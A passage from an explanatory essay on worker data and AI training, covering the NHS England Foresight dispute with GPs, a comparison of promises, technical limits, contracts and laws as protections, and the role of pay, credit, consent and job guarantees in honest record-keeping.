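These terms limit punishment and surveillance, and any improvement in the data would be a side effect. A parcel company could test for this at depots with and without such a clause by checking drivers' explanations of long stops against customers' accounts. If drivers at the protected depots gave more accurate reasons, the clause would also be useful to the people who train the routing software.

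Contracts can also leave the question of AI training open. The agreement that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike set rules on how studios could use AI in writing, but the union only reserved its right to object to studios training AI on writers' scripts.

### The dispute over Foresight

In England, doctors objected when they learned that general practice records had helped train an AI model called Foresight. Researchers at two London universities built it to predict the next event in a patient's medical history. NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) argues that predicting heart attacks or hospital admissions could allow earlier treatment. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion medical events between November 2018 and December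 2023.

NHS England, which runs the country's health service, removed direct identifiers from the data and let only approved researchers into its secure data environment. The data and the trained model had to stay there, and the companies that supplied the computing power could see neither.

The doctors' main complaint was about how the records were used. General practitioners (GPs) had supplied the data for research on Covid-19, and their representatives said they did not know that anyone was using it to train an AI model. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that a joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked for a pause in June 2025 and asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. NHS England agreed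 to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. The secure environment could have worked perfectly without resolving the doctors' complaint, because it controlled only who could see the records.

The doctors distrusted the people who control the system, though they worried more for their patients than for themselves. Pulse does not report that any GP recorded less as a result, but patients could tell their GPs less. If a man does not tell his GP how much he drinks because he expects an AI to learn it, the GP's notes will be incomplete even if the GP keeps them honestly.

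David Wrigley of the BMA welcomed NHS England's verbal commitment to do better but wanted its assurances in writing. In November 2025 the BMA made tougher demands about GP Connect, a separate service for sharing GP records. It wanted NHS England to cover practices for breaches by third parties and to acknowledge clearly that it was accountable for how the service handles information.

Doctors who wanted to know what had gone wrong with Foresight had little official information. The campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the regulator that NHS England could not show it had met its own obligations when it approved the use of the data. The group said the public register had one line from 2020, which did not describe a project that began in 2023. In September 2025 the regulator released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model, according to the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4*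 (2025). medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says nobody has submitted the project for approval since the pause, and the investigation report does not seem to be public. The group campaigns for patients' control over their records, so its account is partisan, but publishing the report could have settled much of the argument.

### A promise, a lock, a contract or a law

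Workers can get four kinds of assurance about what will happen to their records, and each fails in its own way.

| Assurance | What a worker can do if someone breaks it | How it can fail without anyone breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| A manager's promise | Complain, usually to the same management | A new manager changes the policy |
| A technical limit | Little, unless someone independent checks the access logs | Approved users find a new purpose for the data |
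| A contract with a union or works council | Bring a grievance | It expires, or does not mention the new use |
| A law | Go to the regulator or the courts | Another law requires disclosure |

A promise is the easiest protection to offer and can take effect the same day, but workers have to believe it. Some Amazon employees did not believe that token counts would not affect their evaluations, and a later company memo partly supported their doubts. The tracking breaks and exemptions that Meta offered its staff were also concessions that management could have withdrawn with a second memo.

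Technical limits are more convincing to workers when the system never stores data that could be used against them. If a hospital's software stores only a ward's total of late doses, no future manager can look up who gave them. But the hospital also can't identify a nurse who needs help or correct a single wrong entry. If the software stores the names but hides them, staff have to trust whoever controls the settings to keep them hidden.

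A contract works best where a union is strong enough to enforce it. It can also put a worker's representative in charge of the names, as the flight-data programmes do, so staff do not have to rely on the employer's account of who looked at what. A contract may do little for agency nurses or contractors whom the union does not represent.

In Denmark, only a new law could repair the damage, because an existing law had forced the disclosure, and the new law took about four years to arrive. Courts can also undermine a reporting scheme if its protection is too narrow. After three Dutch controllers were prosecuted over an incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, FlightGlobal cited the national air traffic agency's experience with incident reporting as evidence that punishment teaches people to stay quiet.

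Denmark used several kinds of assurance together. The law made it punishable to disclose a name, the locked compartment made disclosure difficult, and Naviair's managers wrote to every controller to explain the system. Controllers still raised doubts about confidentiality at the briefings, so the law alone had not convinced them. A hospital cannot pass a law, but it could negotiate a contract and keep nurses' names out of its managers' reports. For nurses who fear discipline, that combination would probably be more believable than a promise and much quicker than legislation.

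### Pay, credit, consent and job guarantees

These aviation protections all protect workers from punishment. They would do little for a worker who fears replacement, because a report without a name can be just as useful for training an AI to do the job.

Cullen and colleagues found that workers say they would like to own their data individually, although collective ownership works better in the economists' model. The $10 offer in the team's later experiment tested a real choice rather than a stated preference, but it concerned survey answers that people had already given, so it does not show whether payment would make their future records more honest.

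Paying workers for their reports could easily make the reports worse. If a company pays for each correction to its AI assistant, staff have a reason to correct answers that were fine. GAIN Working Group E recommends rewarding people who report, but warns against monthly quotas. Paying for accuracy would avoid this problem only if the company could measure accuracy independently, and then it would need the workers' reports less.

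Credit is hard to combine with confidentiality, because a company cannot publicly thank someone whose name it has removed. Naviair's investigators instead reply privately to each reporter, once when the report arrives and again when they finish the analysis. They also discuss incidents with groups of controllers twice a year. The operators Dekker and Laursen studied seem to have valued that kind of response more than praise. The increase in their reports was observed, but the explanation for it comes from what they said in interviews.

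Consent gives people a way to refuse openly, which is better for the data than silent withholding. But most people in the experiments on AI training agreed without reading the explanation, which suggests that consent does not guarantee much understanding. In *When workers become 'skills'*, Qian and Yu (2026) call for clearer consent and a share of the benefits when companies turn workers' experience into reusable AI instructions. They cite reports of Chinese firms using former employees' chat histories and documents to train AI workers that carry on their tasks. A job guarantee cannot help these employees, since they have already left. Qian and Yu's policy proposal does not test whether either measure would change what people record.

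A guarantee may also protect a worker's job when the threat is to the worker's wage. In the earlier wage example, the AI never takes the worker's job but weakens the worker's position in the second wage talks. A worker with a guaranteed job but no guaranteed wage would therefore still gain by hiding what they know. If a union contract fixed both wages at 50 in advance, the worker would lose nothing by sharing, and the worker and the firm would each end with 100, the same as without AI. But the AI would keep what it had learned after the contract ended, so a worker who expected to negotiate a third wage would have the same reason to hold something back.
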